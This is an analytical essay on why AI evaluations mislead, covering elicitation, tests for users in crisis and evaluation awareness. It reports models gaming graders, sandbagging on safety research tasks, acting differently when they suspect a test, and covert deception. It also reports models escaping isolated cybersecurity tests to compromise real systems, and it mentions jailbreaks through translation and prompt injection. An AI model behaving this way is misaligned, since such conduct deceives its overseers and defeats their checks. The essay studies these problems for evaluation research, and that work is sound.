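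Research on programmers shows how quickly such a result can go out of date. In early 2025, METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, ran a randomised trial in which experienced developers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools. Bengio and colleagues cite it as an exception to the many studies that found AI made people more productive. In February 2026, METR reported that when it repeated the trial with later tools, developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. Many developers had withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI, so METR may have missed some of the largest time savings.

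### Why a score can also be too low

A test can also make a model look weaker than it is if the testers use weak prompts, leave out tools or set a small budget. Getting a model to show what it can do is called *elicitation*. Underestimating a model is especially serious in safety tests, because a regulator might conclude that it can't break into a computer network when it failed only because the testers gave it too little time.

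It is particularly easy to make this mistake with *agents*, AI systems that carry out a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser. Most tests of agents record only whether the agent succeeded. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that testers should also read the *logs*, the record of what the agent received, did and produced. From logs, they and other researchers have found several reasons for scores that were too low:

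| Problem with the test | Effect that researchers found |
|---|---|
| Missing tools | Adding the tools often raised performance by more than 10% |
| Errors in using tools | Accounted for half or more of the failures in some tests |
| Faulty or overly strict grading | Understated one model's performance by 16% and another's by 17% |
| Small budget | In tests of hacking, scores kept rising as agents could process more text |

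Testers have no obvious way to decide how much to spend on each task, because an AI agent's score may keep rising however large the budget is. Suppose an agent solves 20% of hacking tasks with a budget of $10 per task, and each tenfold increase adds ten percentage points. It would then solve 40% with $1,000 per task. A tester who stops at $10 would correctly measure what an attacker with little money could do, but would underestimate a well-funded criminal group.

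Logs also show that some scores are too high because agents found the answers online, copied a solution from a later version of the same software, or changed the code that graded them. Even a correct solution may not be good enough for real work. Kirgis and colleagues cite a finding that the people who maintain software projects would reject about half of the solutions that pass SWE-Bench, a well-known programming test.

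Kirgis and colleagues give their own example, τ-Bench Airline, a test in which an agent handles requests from simulated airline customers. They scored 13 models by the share of tasks each one got right in all five attempts. This measure is demanding, since an agent that succeeds 80% of the time on every task would score only 33% (0.8^5). When they read the logs, they found that 25 of the 50 tasks were flawed, for example because the official answer broke the airline's rules. Removing those tasks raised the average score from 20.8% to 40.0%.

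These figures imply that the models scored only about 1.6% on the flawed tasks, so half of the test was almost impossible to pass. Part of the increase could come from how Kirgis and colleagues looked for flaws. They began with tasks that almost no model solved, and removing hard tasks raises the average. But they checked each task by hand, and another team had independently found many of the same errors.

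The corrected score still doesn't show how often a model breaks the airline's rules when customers push it to. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pushes for something the rules forbid, such as a refund they aren't entitled to. GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although their overall scores were similar. Real customers would soon discover this and make such requests more often than the simulated ones do. So the benchmark understated how well the models could do the work and didn't show how much money some of them might give away.

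### Which design choices decide the direction of the error

Capability scores tend to overstate performance in ordinary use when the tester does part of the user's job. In Bean and colleagues' test of the models alone, the doctors who wrote the scenarios had already collected the relevant symptoms. Similarly, a novice in the laboratory may not know to ask the questions an expert would write for a test, and a nurse may not be able to take photographs as clean as the test images. Scores tend to be too low when real users will have more time, money or skill than the testers, or when a faulty task causes correct work to be scored as a failure. Some models may also do badly on purpose when they recognise a test.

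The right test design therefore depends on which users the tester wants to learn about. Researchers who want to know whether a chatbot helps worried parents should recruit worried parents and let them write their own messages. They need a separate test to learn whether the same model could help an attacker. For that test, they should give the model good tools and a large budget and have skilled people operate it.

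Randomised trials are the best way to measure how much a model helps people, but they can go wrong in ways that drug trials usually don't. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation (2026)* sets out 33 guidelines for them, based largely on Shadish, Cook and Campbell's account of validity. One danger is that people in the comparison group use AI anyway. If a model doubles the success rate from 10% to 20%, but a quarter of the comparison group secretly uses it, that group's rate rises to 12.5% and the model appears to raise the success rate by a factor of only 1.6. Hong and colleagues blocked AI websites to prevent this, and only 4 of the 76 people in their comparison group reported occasional use.

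A developer may also update a model during a trial. The guidelines advise researchers to fix the version so they know what they tested. Hong and colleagues instead added new models as companies released them. This made the trial more like real use, since an attacker would also switch to a better model, but the result is an average over several models.

The guidelines also set a stricter threshold for statistical significance for new claims about cause and effect, 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. This makes sense when a company claims its product makes workers more productive. It is riskier when the claim is that a model helps people do harm, because a trial would need about 70% more participants to have the same chance of detecting the effect. Hong and colleagues' trial was already too small at the usual threshold. For dangerous capabilities, it would be better to report the largest effect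 that the data cannot rule out, as the 2008 American rule on the heart risks of diabetes drugs required until regulators withdrew it in 2020.

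## Do AI safety tests cover the users most at risk?

A trial that recruits students or the general public will include few people who are suicidal, psychotic or heavily dependent on a chatbot, and investigators usually turn away those they identify. Most safety tests of chatbots involve no human users. Testers write the messages or have another model write them, so a test covers vulnerable people only if someone thought to imitate them.

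### Who is at higher risk?

A group can be at higher risk because its members discuss dangerous subjects with chatbots more often, or because a bad reply hurts them more. There is much more evidence about how people use chatbots than about how much harm results.

The risk is clearest for people in a mental health crisis. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites a study in which language models replied inappropriately to at least 20% of short cases about people with psychiatric symptoms, compared with 7% for 16 human therapists. In a survey of 2,000 British adults for the charity Mental Health UK, 37% had used a chatbot for their mental health. Of those, 20% said it had helped them avoid a possible crisis, but 11% said it had given them harmful information about suicide, and 9% said it had triggered thoughts of self-harm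 or suicide. The survey can't show what would have happened to these people without a chatbot.

Minors seem less likely than young adults to ask AI systems for mental health advice. In an American survey of people aged 12 to 21, 13.1% of all respondents had done so, compared with 22.2% of those aged 18 to 21. The worry about minors is mainly what a bad reply might do to them. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI, alleging that it was responsible for their child's death. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, agreed to settle lawsuits that several families had brought over teenagers' suicides, though a settlement doesn't establish what caused a death.

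Developers can't assume that an age limit keeps minors away. Common Sense Media (2026), an American organisation that reviews technology for families, found that Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, often asks users to confirm their age before discussing mental health, but that these checks are not foolproof.

Two studies suggest that chatbots may put isolated heavy users at risk. In a four-week study of 981 people, those who used a chatbot more each day reported more loneliness and less socialising. Participants chose how much to use it, so the loneliness may have come first. A three-week experiment with 1,364 American adults avoided that problem by assigning some participants a chatbot that flattered them. Those participants became nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from the chatbot as from close friends and family. This could harm people with few friends, but the experiment did not show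 that it did.

Speakers of poorly covered languages are the least studied. In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and for 79% of the requests at least one translation got past GPT-4's safeguards. GPT-4 is now old, and the researchers were imitating attackers, not people in distress. Still, a model trained mostly on English could plausibly also miss signs of distress in other languages. Some of the signs differ too, and Peart and colleagues cite research in South India, where women often expressed distress through physical complaints.

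### How many users are in crisis?

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.15% of ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% show possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania. OpenAI reported around 800 million weekly users that month, so the two groups contain about 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

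OpenAI can't have staff read everyone's conversations, so an estimate like this has to rely on a classifier, software that sorts conversations into those with and without the signs. Every classifier makes mistakes, and with something this rare, the mistakes matter a lot:

> share flagged = (true share × share of true cases caught) + ((1 − true share) × share of other users wrongly flagged)

The table shows three invented classifiers. Each would flag 0.15% of users.

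| True cases caught | Other users wrongly flagged | True share of users | People, out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% | 0.06% | 500,000 |
| 80% | 0.01% | 0.18% | 1.4 million |
| 50% | 0.01% | 0.28% | 2.2 million |

A classifier that wrongly flagged 0.15% of users would produce OpenAI's figure even if nobody were suicidal. OpenAI may have corrected for such errors, but outsiders can't check this without the error rates. The figure also counts only "explicit" signs, so it leaves out people who only hint at suicide. Because it is a weekly figure, it can't be used to work out how many different people are affected over a year.

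Even so, the estimate is useful for designing tests. If 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning, testers would need to pick about 200,000 users at random to find 300 who do. They have to over-sample this group instead, as medical researchers do with frail patients.

### Hints spread over a conversation

Developers have reported large improvements on their own tests. OpenAI said that GPT-5's compliance with its rules for replying to delusion, psychosis and mania rose from 27% to 93%. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 56% for Opus 4.1. Peart and colleagues object that OpenAI's figures come from conversations in which users state their distress clearly.

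People who work with vulnerable clients often judge risk from many small signs. British domestic abuse workers use a checklist, and 14 or more "yes" answers normally send a case to a panel of several agencies. In six domestic homicide reviews, practitioners said they might have judged the risk differently if someone had read the earlier assessments together. A test with one message per case can't show whether a model would combine such signs.

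Peart and colleagues tested this with three mental health support workers in London. They wrote nine scenarios about depression, psychosis and domestic abuse, in which a user asks for everyday help, such as what to cook with pasta and an egg, and gives five hints, such as "sorry slow, not sleeping well". The researchers either put all five hints in the 21st message or spread them over messages 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21. They kept the rest of the user's messages the same.

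Two of the support workers decided how strongly a model should respond in each scenario, from gently suggesting support to putting the user's safety ahead of the task. A reply met the standard if it was at least as strong as the milder of their two answers. Over more than 7,400 conversations, the results were:

| Model | Met the standard, hints in one message | Met the standard, hints spread out | Suggested some support, hints spread out |
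|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% | 71% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% | 57% |

Support workers' expectations don't explain the drop, since only one worker expected a milder response to spread-out hints, and only in one scenario. The wording doesn't explain it either. The researchers had edited the hints to read naturally as one message, but all six models still responded more weakly to spread-out hints when the wording was identical.

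These figures may make some models look worse than they are, because the researchers graded only the reply to message 21. A model that told the user to see a doctor after message 16 and didn't repeat the advice could fail. The comparison between developers may also be biased, because the grader was another Claude model. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, written for grant applicants, lists using a model to grade related models as a common fault. One researcher graded 80 replies by hand and agreed closely with the model, so a large bias seems unlikely. A preference for Claude also would not explain why GPT-5.5 fell from 59% to 3%.

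A bigger problem is that the researchers tested the models without the standing instructions, memory and safety filters that a consumer app adds. Anthropic advises against judging a consumer chatbot this way, though it has run its own suicide and self-harm tests without standing instructions to get a clearer view of the model's underlying tendencies. That is a sensible way to study a model, but it may not show how the app would respond to someone in crisis.

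Peart and colleagues suggest that developers focus on explicit crises partly because a rule for handling them can be written, tested and defended afterwards. State laws may encourage this focus. California and New York require companion chatbots to respond when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, but their laws do not cover distress that emerges gradually and indirectly.

### Longer conversations

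Both versions of Peart and colleagues' conversations had 21 user messages, so comparing them shows the effect of spreading hints out but not the effect of conversation length. Kalinich and colleagues came closer to studying length. They inserted statements, some expressing suicidal thoughts and some not, into real psychotherapy transcripts after 0 to 200 turns, and found that models flagged suicidal thoughts less reliably the later they appeared. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows. Some real conversations run to thousands of turns over several weeks, and a test of 200 turns can't show how well safeguards work in them.

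Anthropic recommends grading whole conversations. Its *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) says that a safety evaluation should measure whether a model's response makes harm more or less likely, and how severe the harm would be. It also says that any claim that one model is safer than the last is only as sound as the evaluation behind it. Business Standard reports that the company fails a model that gives an inappropriate reply at any point in a simulated conversation.

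This strict rule makes sense when one reply could do serious harm, but it makes scores depend on the length of the conversation. If a model gives a bad reply 1% of the time, independently of what came before, it will fail 19% of conversations with 21 replies and 63% of those with 100. Readers can therefore compare failure rates only between tests of similar length, and a higher failure rate in longer conversations doesn't by itself show that safeguards weaken as a conversation goes on. To show that, developers would need to publish how often the model fails at each turn.

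The rule also works only if the grader reads each reply in light of everything the user has said. If a user mentions sleeping badly and asks for a recipe, a reply that gives only the recipe may seem harmless, but it looks worse to a grader who knows the user has also stopped eating and seeing friends.

Anthropic also criticises tests that count refusals. A model that refused every question about suicide would score perfectly on such a test and leave a suicidal person with no help. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan quotes the company as saying that declining to engage with a user in crisis "is, itself, a failure". Anthropic therefore recommends measuring both harmful compliance and unnecessary refusals. Refusing too often in subjects such as biology mostly inconveniences users, but either error could be fatal for a suicidal user, so a developer can't make a model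 safe just by making it more cautious.

Anthropic's guidance for grant applicants suggests a rough minimum of 100 different cases for a complex test with several turns. That is a reasonable number for finding common faults, but it can miss rarer ones. By the rule of three, 100 conversations without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 3%, and 3% of 1.2 million people a week is 36,000.

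### Substitutes for vulnerable users

Expert-written cases, like those of Peart and colleagues, give testers the most control, because every model receives the same messages and the experts can say in advance what a good reply would be. But experts can disagree about what counts as good. When three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies, they agreed poorly because they gave different weight to safety, keeping the person engaged and cultural context. The two support workers agreed more often, in 15 of 18 cases. Scripted messages are also fixed in advance, so if a model asks whether the user is all right, the next message may be on an unrelated subject. The support workers drew on years of experience, but nobody compared their scripts with what real users in distress write.

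Simulated users can react, because another model plays the person. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), the model played teenagers using profiles that clinicians had written, including each teenager's history, available support and reason for turning to a chatbot. A second clinician checked that the age, wording and level of risk sounded realistic. Clinicians gave the simulated replies 24 ratings for realism, two or three per conversation, so they rated at most 12 conversations. No teenagers rated the replies, and clinicians may not know how a 14-year-old writes to a chatbot.

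Other developers of such tests also have to make simulated users realistic. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) uses a simulator instructed to write briefly and reveal things gradually, with small changes added to its typing. Five of the researchers' own experts then rated the realism. The conversations last at most six turns. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) uses 20-turn conversations, and a model grades every user message for risk and every chatbot reply for whether it recognised that risk.

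Tests with simulated users have found serious failures. Wei and colleagues ran 15-turn conversations in which the signs of suicide risk depended on cultural knowledge, such as a planned visit to a forest in Japan known for suicides. GPT-4o mini referred to the risk in 5.6% of its replies, GPT-4o in 8.3% and the newer GPT-5 in 41.7%. A developer can learn a lot from a failure like this even if the simulated user is not very realistic, but a good score is harder to trust. In Bean and colleagues' trial of medical chatbots, simulated patients did far better than real people, and their results did not predict real people's results well.

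Researchers can use real conversations, with names and other personal details removed, instead of guessing what people write. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) uses WildChat, a collection of conversations that people agreed to share in return for free use of a chatbot. The researchers tested 26 models on opening messages, and also selected 229 conversations in which the first violation came after the first reply. These conversations provided 728 checks for unwanted behaviour that a test of opening messages would have missed.

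But these conversations had only two to five turns. Users wrote the later messages in reply to a different model, so those messages may not fit the new model's replies. Probably few of the people who agree to share their conversations are confiding suicidal thoughts, and removing names may not hide the identity of someone with an unusual life story. WildChat also doesn't record what happened to the users afterwards, so researchers can't use it to tell which replies led to harm.

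Developers could combine these methods better than outsiders can, because they have access to users' private conversations. They could check whether simulated users reveal distress as slowly as real ones, and whether models that fail more often with simulated users also fail more often with real ones. Anthropic calls simulated users "useful but imperfect" and asks applicants to validate them against real use where possible, but most applicants won't have access to the conversations they would need.

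The same guidance asks for tests that allow for local slang, coded terms and crisis services. Translating an English test would not be enough, because the translation could keep a hint that means nothing locally and give another country's helpline number. Peart and colleagues wrote their scripts in English, in the voice of one young person.

### Should researchers test chatbots on people in crisis?

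Researchers have strong reasons not to test AI models on people in crisis. They would knowingly let someone in danger rely on a model that might give a harmful reply, and that person may be unable to weigh the risks before consenting. The participant would bear the risk, while most of the benefit would go to the developer and later users. A researcher who sees a dangerous reply must also step in, so the test could never measure the harm that would have followed.

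The reply is that releasing a chatbot exposes at-risk users anyway, just as doctors may later prescribe a drug to patients who were excluded from its trial. If OpenAI's estimate is roughly right, more than a million people a week show signs of suicidal planning in their conversations with ChatGPT, usually with no clinician monitoring them.

I think this reply justifies studies that make participants safer than they would be in ordinary use, but it doesn't justify giving people in crisis an unreleased model with known faults, or removing a safeguard to see what happens. It also assumes that the developer will release the model whatever happens. A developer that finds serious failures in tests with scripts or simulated users should fix them before involving anyone vulnerable.

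In a trial published in 2025, Heinz and colleagues gave 106 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders access to Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy. Staff monitored the messages and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct the chatbot. But the trial excluded people who were actively suicidal, as trials of depression drugs often do. A 2014 review by Dazzi and colleagues found no significant increase in suicidal thoughts among people whom researchers had asked about suicide, although some researchers fear that raising the subject could do harm.

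Researchers could go further without adding much risk. They could recruit people who already confide in a chatbot, randomly give some of them a version with extra safeguards, and have clinicians monitor both groups. They could also ask people who have recovered from a crisis to identify which replies in their old conversations helped and which made things worse.

Research with minors is harder because investigators usually need a parent's consent. Teenagers who hide their distress from their parents are unlikely to join such a study, and they may be the ones who confide most in a chatbot.

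## Do AI models behave in tests as they do in deployment?

A test with realistic users and messages can still mislead if the model treats tests differently from real work. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software that recognised the emissions test, but a language model may recognise a staged situation without such engineering, because its training text includes many descriptions of AI tests. If it then changes its behaviour, the test will misrepresent how it behaves in deployment. The model might look safer than it is because it hides bad behaviour, or less safe because it misjudges what the testers want and does worse than usual.

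Tests also differ from deployment in the format of the questions and the software around the model, so a difference in the model's behavior doesn't prove that it noticed it was being tested.

### Measuring evaluation awareness

The simplest way to check whether a model can recognize a test is to show it a transcript and ask whether it comes from one. In 2025 Needham and colleagues did this with nine models and 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, half from tests and half from real use. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* gives the results on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents. On ordinary chats, the best models scored only 0.71 to 0.77. Two human reviewers scored 0.81 on chats and 0.996 on agent transcripts.

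Some models named the benchmark a task came from, and others cited unusual formatting or made-up web pages. Models could often identify a test's purpose too. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so correctly 93% of the time when the question stated that a transcript was a test, and nearly half the time when given an open question without that hint.

This method measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked, which is easier than noticing one in the middle of a task. Some models treated the question itself as a sign that they were in a test. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that a more recent model recognised standard safety tests close to 100% of the time, but that figure also came from asking the model.

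The models in Needham and colleagues' study also classified too many conversations as tests, an error that matters more after release, when tests are rare. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and mistakes 10% of real conversations for tests. When it suspects a test, it will be right 90% of the time if half of all conversations are tests, but less than 1% of the time if only one in 1,000 is. If it changed its behaviour whenever it suspected a test, it would also do so in 10% of real conversations.

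Researchers can instead look for unprompted remarks about being tested in the reasoning that many models write out before they act. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied a wider category, *metagaming*, which includes reasoning about how a task is scored or supervised. Metagaming became more common during part of the training of OpenAI's o3 model.

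A model can recognise a test without writing anything about it, or mention that it may be in a test without acting on that. During training, it can also come to mention tests less often while still recognising them as often as before. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, and adds that the older model was already highly aware, sometimes without saying so.

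A model's written reasoning does not always reveal that it is underperforming. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as work on capabilities. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, reports that the model met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria on the safety tasks and 16% on the others. OpenAI's researchers had first noticed the problem in their own work. In most of those sessions, the reasoning contained no obvious decision to do badly, so someone relying on it would usually have missed the problem. One researcher said they had no evidence that the underperformance was strategic, and that the model may have found the tasks suspicious but not wanted to refuse openly.

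The third method is to alter the model's internal signals. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers. Researchers record these numbers while the model processes texts that look like tests and texts that don't, and treat the average difference as a signal for "this is a test". They then weaken or strengthen that signal while the model works to see whether its behaviour changes. When Anthropic weakened such signals in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model misbehaved more in some tests.

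Suppressing a model's internal signal that it is being tested can reveal the influence of awareness that the model never mentions. But the signal may also carry something else, such as general caution, and a less cautious model would probably behave worse with real users too. Researchers can partly check for this by making random changes of the same size to the model's internal numbers. Outsiders can rarely run these experiments because most leading developers keep their models' internals private.

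In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025. They judged that the evidence leaned slightly against *situational awareness*, which includes a model's knowledge of itself and of tests. The studies that reported situational awareness could not separate self-knowledge from memorised text, but more generous scoring could have reversed the verdict. This distinction matters less for safety testing, because a model that has memorised a benchmark can behave differently on it without knowing anything about itself.

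### A test in which awareness improved behaviour

The best-known evidence that models behave better when they notice a test comes from a joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports how often models took *covert actions*, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to the task. After the researchers trained two models to reason about written rules against deception before acting, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

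The training also made the models' remarks about being tested more explicit. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*, covert actions increased when the researchers removed these remarks from the models' reasoning and decreased when they added them, so awareness of being tested seems to have caused some of the good behaviour. OpenAI acknowledged that greater awareness may have confounded the results, which also relied on being able to read and trust the models' reasoning.

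Awareness of being tested could explain the whole improvement only if the models almost always noticed the test. Suppose that after training, o3 never acted covertly when it noticed a test and did so as often as before when it didn't. For its rate of covert action to fall from 13% to 0.4%, it would have to overlook the test in at most about 3% of attempts (0.4 ÷ 13). Noticing the test that often seems unlikely for a model from 2025, so the training probably also reduced covert action directly. The researchers had no matching cases from deployment, so we don't know how much of the benefit would remain in real use.

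### The same decision in a test and in real coding work

OpenAI later made that comparison for a different behaviour. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how agents respond to a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. They compared six models' results in a safety test with the models' behaviour in similar situations in production.

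Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a comparison between a test of whether models respect warnings and real cases from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six models succeeded less often in the test than in real work, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Statements that they were being evaluated appeared in the models' reasoning in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

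Their success in the test depended heavily on what they thought it was for:

| What the model thought the test measured | Success |
|---|---|
| Whether it respects warnings (correct) | 61.3% |
| Whether it resists malicious instructions | 22.8% |
| All attempts | 46.1% |

In an attack called *prompt injection*, someone hides instructions in a file or web page that an agent will read, and a safe agent ignores them. A genuine warning in a file also contains instructions for the agent, so a model may understandably mistake it for a planted instruction and ignore it to pass what it believes is a safety test.

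Suspicion of a test probably can't explain the gap without the wrong guess. The share of cases in which a model mentioned being evaluated differed by at most 79 points between the test and real work (83.7 − 4.6), so suspicion alone would have to lower a model's success rate by at least 47 points (37.4 ÷ 0.79) to produce the 37.4-point gap in success.

Hsu and Arnesen also found in an experiment that telling the agent it was being evaluated did not significantly change its success rate. Telling it the correct purpose of the test raised the rate substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose lowered it. This rules out a mere correlation between correct guesses and success, which could arise, for example, if better models both guess better and respect more warnings.

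The first result is weaker evidence than it looks, because most agents already suspected a test. If suspicion did lower success by 47 points, telling every agent it was being tested would lower the overall rate by about 8 to 20 points, since only 16% to 43% of attempts hadn't mentioned an evaluation. A small experiment could miss a drop of 8 points, though probably not one of 20. The second result has a simpler explanation, since telling an agent that the test measures respect for warnings comes close to telling it to respect them. The experiment therefore shows that an agent's interpretation of the test matters, but not how strongly the agent's own guesses affect its behavior.

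Wrong guesses may not explain the whole gap either. If all attempts had succeeded at the same rate as those with the correct guess, overall success would have risen by about 15 points, from 46.1% to 61.3%. That increase is larger than the smallest gap but less than half of the largest. The comparison is rough because the increase is an overall figure, while the gaps are for individual models.

The rest of the gap may come from the matching of cases, which Hsu and Arnesen describe as approximate. Suppose a model follows 90% of plain warnings and 40% of ambiguous ones. If testers use equal numbers of each, it succeeds 65% of the time. If nine in ten warnings in real work are plain, it succeeds 85% of the time. The test understates its success by 20 points, although the model behaves the same way in both places. Testers have good reason to over-sample hard cases, but they have to reweight the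 result to reflect the mix of cases in real work.

The production figures could also be wrong. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that its monitors can miss misbehaviour in real use, and that when a safeguard blocks an action, researchers can't learn what the model would have done without it. If an ignored warning is harder to spot in the records of a long, messy coding session than in a prepared test, the model will appear to succeed more often in real work than it does.

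OpenAI reported that models that scored better in the test also tended to do better in production. This is a weak check because it covers only six models, but it resembles the record of car crash ratings, which rank groups of cars roughly correctly but don't predict the number of deaths. A developer could use such a test to choose the safer of two models, but the failure rate is not a reliable estimate of how often customers' agents will ignore a warning.

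### Why awareness can push results either way

The two OpenAI studies measured different behaviours, which may be enough to explain why their results differ. A model that recognises a test of deception can usually infer that the testers want honesty. Recognising the test of warnings helped less, because the model also had to work out whether the text was a warning it should respect or an attack it should resist.

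Training probably matters too. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment, published in August 2026, in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on badly designed tasks that rewarded cheating. The resulting model cheated on graded tasks but was no worse than the ordinary version on ethical tasks that involved no grading. For example, it refused to help a user with a terrorist plot. It complied with such requests only when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible.

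A test with obvious signs of grading would overstate the danger that model poses to ordinary users, but it would hide the danger from a model that has learned to appear honest whenever a situation looks like a test. Developers can't tell in advance which kind of model they have by counting how often it mentions being tested.

According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 risk report says the company's models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and that its ways of measuring this are imperfect. If models do recognise tests this often, good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. The report also says models may understand how they are monitored better than researchers think, which would make it easier for them to exploit gaps in the monitoring.

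Anthropic's warning that the error could be larger than developers can currently detect is compatible with Hsu and Arnesen, who measured the direction of the error for one behaviour. The fact that six models did worse in a test of warnings provides little reassurance about a model that might conceal something.

Anthropic also discusses *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does badly in a test. It might do so because someone instructed it to, or to improve its chances of release or avoid closer monitoring. A misleadingly low score in a behavioural safety evaluation, like the one on warnings, makes the model look more dangerous than it is. But a low score in a test of whether it can help make a weapon makes it look less dangerous, so the developer may release it with too few safeguards.

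To find out what decides the direction, researchers would need to vary two beliefs separately in the same models: whether they are being tested, and what the testers want. They could use one set of tasks where the right action is obvious and another where it depends on context, and match both with cases from real use. If the explanation above is correct, models that believe they are being tested should behave better when the right action is obvious, while their guess about the test's purpose should matter more when it depends on context. Researchers should also repeat the experiment at several points in training, since models may learn new associations with tests.

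More realistic tests would reduce the problem even if we don't know whether models behave the same way in tests and deployment. Anthropic now bases some scenarios on records of real internal work and supports them with realistic computer systems. OpenAI warns that stronger models notice subtler inconsistencies, so a scenario that looked real to one generation may look artificial to the next. Models also remark on being tested less often when scenarios are more realistic, but they may still suspect a test without mentioning it.

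### Question format and software

Even a model that never recognised a test could behave differently in deployment because the testers presented the task in a different form. Many safety benchmarks give the model multiple-choice questions directly. In a product, users usually write in their own words, and their requests may pass through a *scaffold*, which is software that divides up tasks, calls tools or combines answers.

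Gringras (2026) measured both effects in *Safety Under Scaffolding*. The main experiment gave six leading models questions about social bias, truthfulness, unnecessary refusal and *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with users rather than answer accurately. The models answered directly and through three kinds of scaffold, producing 60,112 scored results. A smaller experiment compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same questions.

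| Change to the test | Change in measured safety (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Open-ended instead of multiple choice, social bias | +4.8 |
| Open-ended instead of multiple choice, sycophancy | +19.6 |
| Scaffold that alternates reasoning and actions | −0.8 |
| Scaffold with several agents | −0.8 |
| Scaffold that splits the question into parts | −7.3 |

The last scaffold produced about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions. It divided each question among several copies of the model, usually without the answer options, and then had the model choose an option based on their replies. The extra unsafe answers more likely came from splitting up the question or turning free replies back into a choice than from removing the options, since open-ended questions gave higher safety scores on bias and sycophancy.

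A different scaffold, which gave the whole question to three copies of the model, made almost no difference. With open-ended questions, 837 of 1,100 answers were acceptable with the scaffold and 843 without it. With multiple choice, 772 were acceptable either way. So what the model saw and how its answer was scored mattered more than whether it ran inside a scaffold.

Part of the format effect comes from how the answers were scored. Software picked out the chosen option in the multiple-choice version, while another language model judged the open-ended replies. Gringras therefore doesn't claim that a model becomes safer when the options are removed. Searching the same replies for keywords to identify refusals, instead of using a language model as judge, would have changed four of five exploratory findings and reversed some of them.

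The effect also varied widely between models. With the scaffold that split up questions, Claude Opus 4.6's score on sycophancy fell by 16.8 points and Llama 4's rose by 18.8. A company that relied on the average would get the direction wrong for Llama 4 and underestimate the loss for Opus. Gringras built much of the testing software with Opus 4.6, which could have favoured that model, but still found an average loss after excluding Opus from the analysis.

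Scores on tests of ordinary work vary in the same way. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that when Epoch AI, a research organisation, changed only the scaffold, scores on a programming test moved by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. In a newer test of everyday tasks, Meta's Muse Wonder Full succeeded 56% of the time in one software environment and 38.1% in another, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed over a third of everyday tasks*. GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 in the first environment but lost to it in the second.

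These differences are as large as some of the gaps between testing and real work in Hsu and Arnesen's study, and nobody would attribute them to a model suspecting that it is being tested. Before blaming evaluation awareness for a gap, researchers should run the test with the same software, tools and standing instructions as the product. If the gap remains, they can change what the model believes about the test.

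### Tests that reached real systems

In July 2026, models got past the controls on OpenAI cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be isolated from the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to IT-Online's *When AI goes rogue, the right words matter* (2026). Business Standard adds that the models had become focused on solving the test and tried to get information about it.

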